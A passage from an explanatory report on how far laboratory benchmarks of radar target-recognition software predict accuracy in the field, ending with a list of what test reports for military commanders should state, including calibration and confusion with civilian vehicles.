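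Both patterns could occur in target recognition. On MSTAR, a network can identify most vehicles from either the ground or the vehicle's echoes. A change that removes one of these clues may do little harm, but a second change that removes the other could cause a large loss, so the combined loss would exceed the sum of the separate losses. If a network relies almost entirely on the ground, though, a new place removes most of its accuracy, and a new angle can then lower it only a little further. This explanation is an inference from the masking experiments, and no test has confirmed it on radar images.

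Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with others. In ATRNet-STAR, however, HDANet's design helped in new scenes but not at new depression angles, so a developer cannot assume that a fix for one condition will work for another.

Researchers could test the rules on radar images with the missions from Wise and colleagues. Starting from a baseline, one mission changes the clutter, another adds look-alike vehicles, a third widens the range of targets, and the last makes all three changes. Researchers would have to switch off the software's learning between missions, or its improvement would hide part of the loss of accuracy. The missions also stay at depression angles of 15° to 17° and require the software only to decide whether a target is present, so they cannot show how a new angle combines with other changes.

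Tests on camera images have begun to combine conditions. *Benchmarking the Robustness of UAV Tracking Against Common Corruptions* (2024) applies two or three artificial effects at once, drawn from weather, sensor noise and blur. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of software that finds people in aerial search-and-rescue images, applies such effects one at a time, although a real flood at night combines several. In that test, simulated low light alone could reduce the share of people found to zero, and in those cases adding rain or blur could not reduce it further.

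### What a laboratory score can support

Accuracy in the field is an average over all the conditions that occur:

A_field = P(c₁) · A(c₁) + P(c₂) · A(c₂) + …

Here P(c) is the share of sightings that happen under condition c, and A(c) is the accuracy under that condition. A benchmark measures A for a few conditions and usually provides no information about P. If the tested conditions account for 70% of the sightings in an operation and the software is right on 90% of those, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 63% to 93%, depending on the other 30%. An enemy can also change P by moving into the conditions where the software does worst.

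Benchmark scores therefore don't reliably predict field performance, even when the two happen to match. Simpson's 25% is close to the 21% that ConvNeXt scored at 60° after training at 15°, but the sensors, targets and size of the change were different.

The benchmarks are better at showing which changes reduce accuracy most. In the official ATRNet-STAR results, six very different networks (ConvNeXt, SARATR-X, HiViT, VGG16, HDANet and LDSF) all scored at most 43.1% on new scenes, depression angles or azimuths, and at least 55.1% on a new band or polarisation. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that a change of angle affects a target's appearance more than a change of band or polarisation, especially when the angle change is large.

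The ranking among the more harmful changes is less certain. ConvNeXt did worst in new scenes, while VGG16 and HDANet did worst at new azimuths. The ranking also depends on the size of the change tested, and the azimuth test makes a very large one. It is still reasonable to test a classifier in a new place or at a very different angle before testing it in a new frequency band, at least when the radar is otherwise similar.

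A low score is also more informative than a high one. If a network fails when the scene changes, its user should expect the same weakness to recur unless somebody retrains it, whereas a high score shows only that the network passed in the scenes tested. Developers may get no warning that it will fail elsewhere, just as the failure of networks trained on simulated images went unnoticed until someone tested them on measured ones.

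### What a test report should state

Lowrance and colleagues argue that commanders need a sense of how a system performs in conditions similar to their own. Shaya recommends that researchers report accuracy with the vehicle removed and with the background removed, which takes only two extra training runs per setting, and the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. A commander would need those results and several others:

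- The version of the software, the date of the test, and whether the developers had seen the test images beforehand.
- The task and the meaning of a correct answer, since finding a vehicle, naming it and keeping a lock on it are different achievements. The report should also list the possible answers.
- How many different vehicles, places and days the test covered. A thousand images of one tank say little about other tanks.
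- The angles, sensors and terrain in the training library for each vehicle type, so that a user can see which vehicles have gaps.
- Accuracy under each condition and under each combination that the testers tried, with margins of error and a list of conditions they did not try.
- The share of vehicles missed, the number of false alarms per square kilometre, and how common real targets were.
- Which objects the software confused with which, including friendly and civilian vehicles. Lowrance and colleagues regard labelling a T-72 as a T-90 as a relatively minor error, but labelling a bus as a missile launcher could kill its passengers.
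- How often the software was right at each level of confidence, measured under changed conditions as well as familiar ones, and how often it declined to answer.
- The accuracy of analysts on the same images, with and without the software, and the time they had for each image.

For confidence, Wise and colleagues offer a ready-made measure for software that decides whether a target is present:

(E + 1 − D) / 2

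E is the typical difference between the stated probability of a target and the actual share of targets, calculated over five equal groups of chips. D is the probability that a randomly chosen target receives a higher score than a randomly chosen non-target. A perfect system scores 0 on the combined measure, which penalises software that states the wrong probabilities even if it separates targets from other objects well. Accuracy alone would not reveal this fault. A report should also give E and D separately, because a commander can allow for a known bias in the probabilities but cannot repair poor sorting.

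Even a complete test report goes out of date when the system changes. The U.S. Department of Defense (2025) guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems lists rapid configuration changes as one reason it is hard to generalise from particular tests. After an overnight retraining like the one in 2022, the software in use is no longer the version that the testers measured. A short repeat test on about fifty different vehicles in the local conditions can reveal the worst unexpected losses of accuracy, if somebody knows for certain what each vehicle is.
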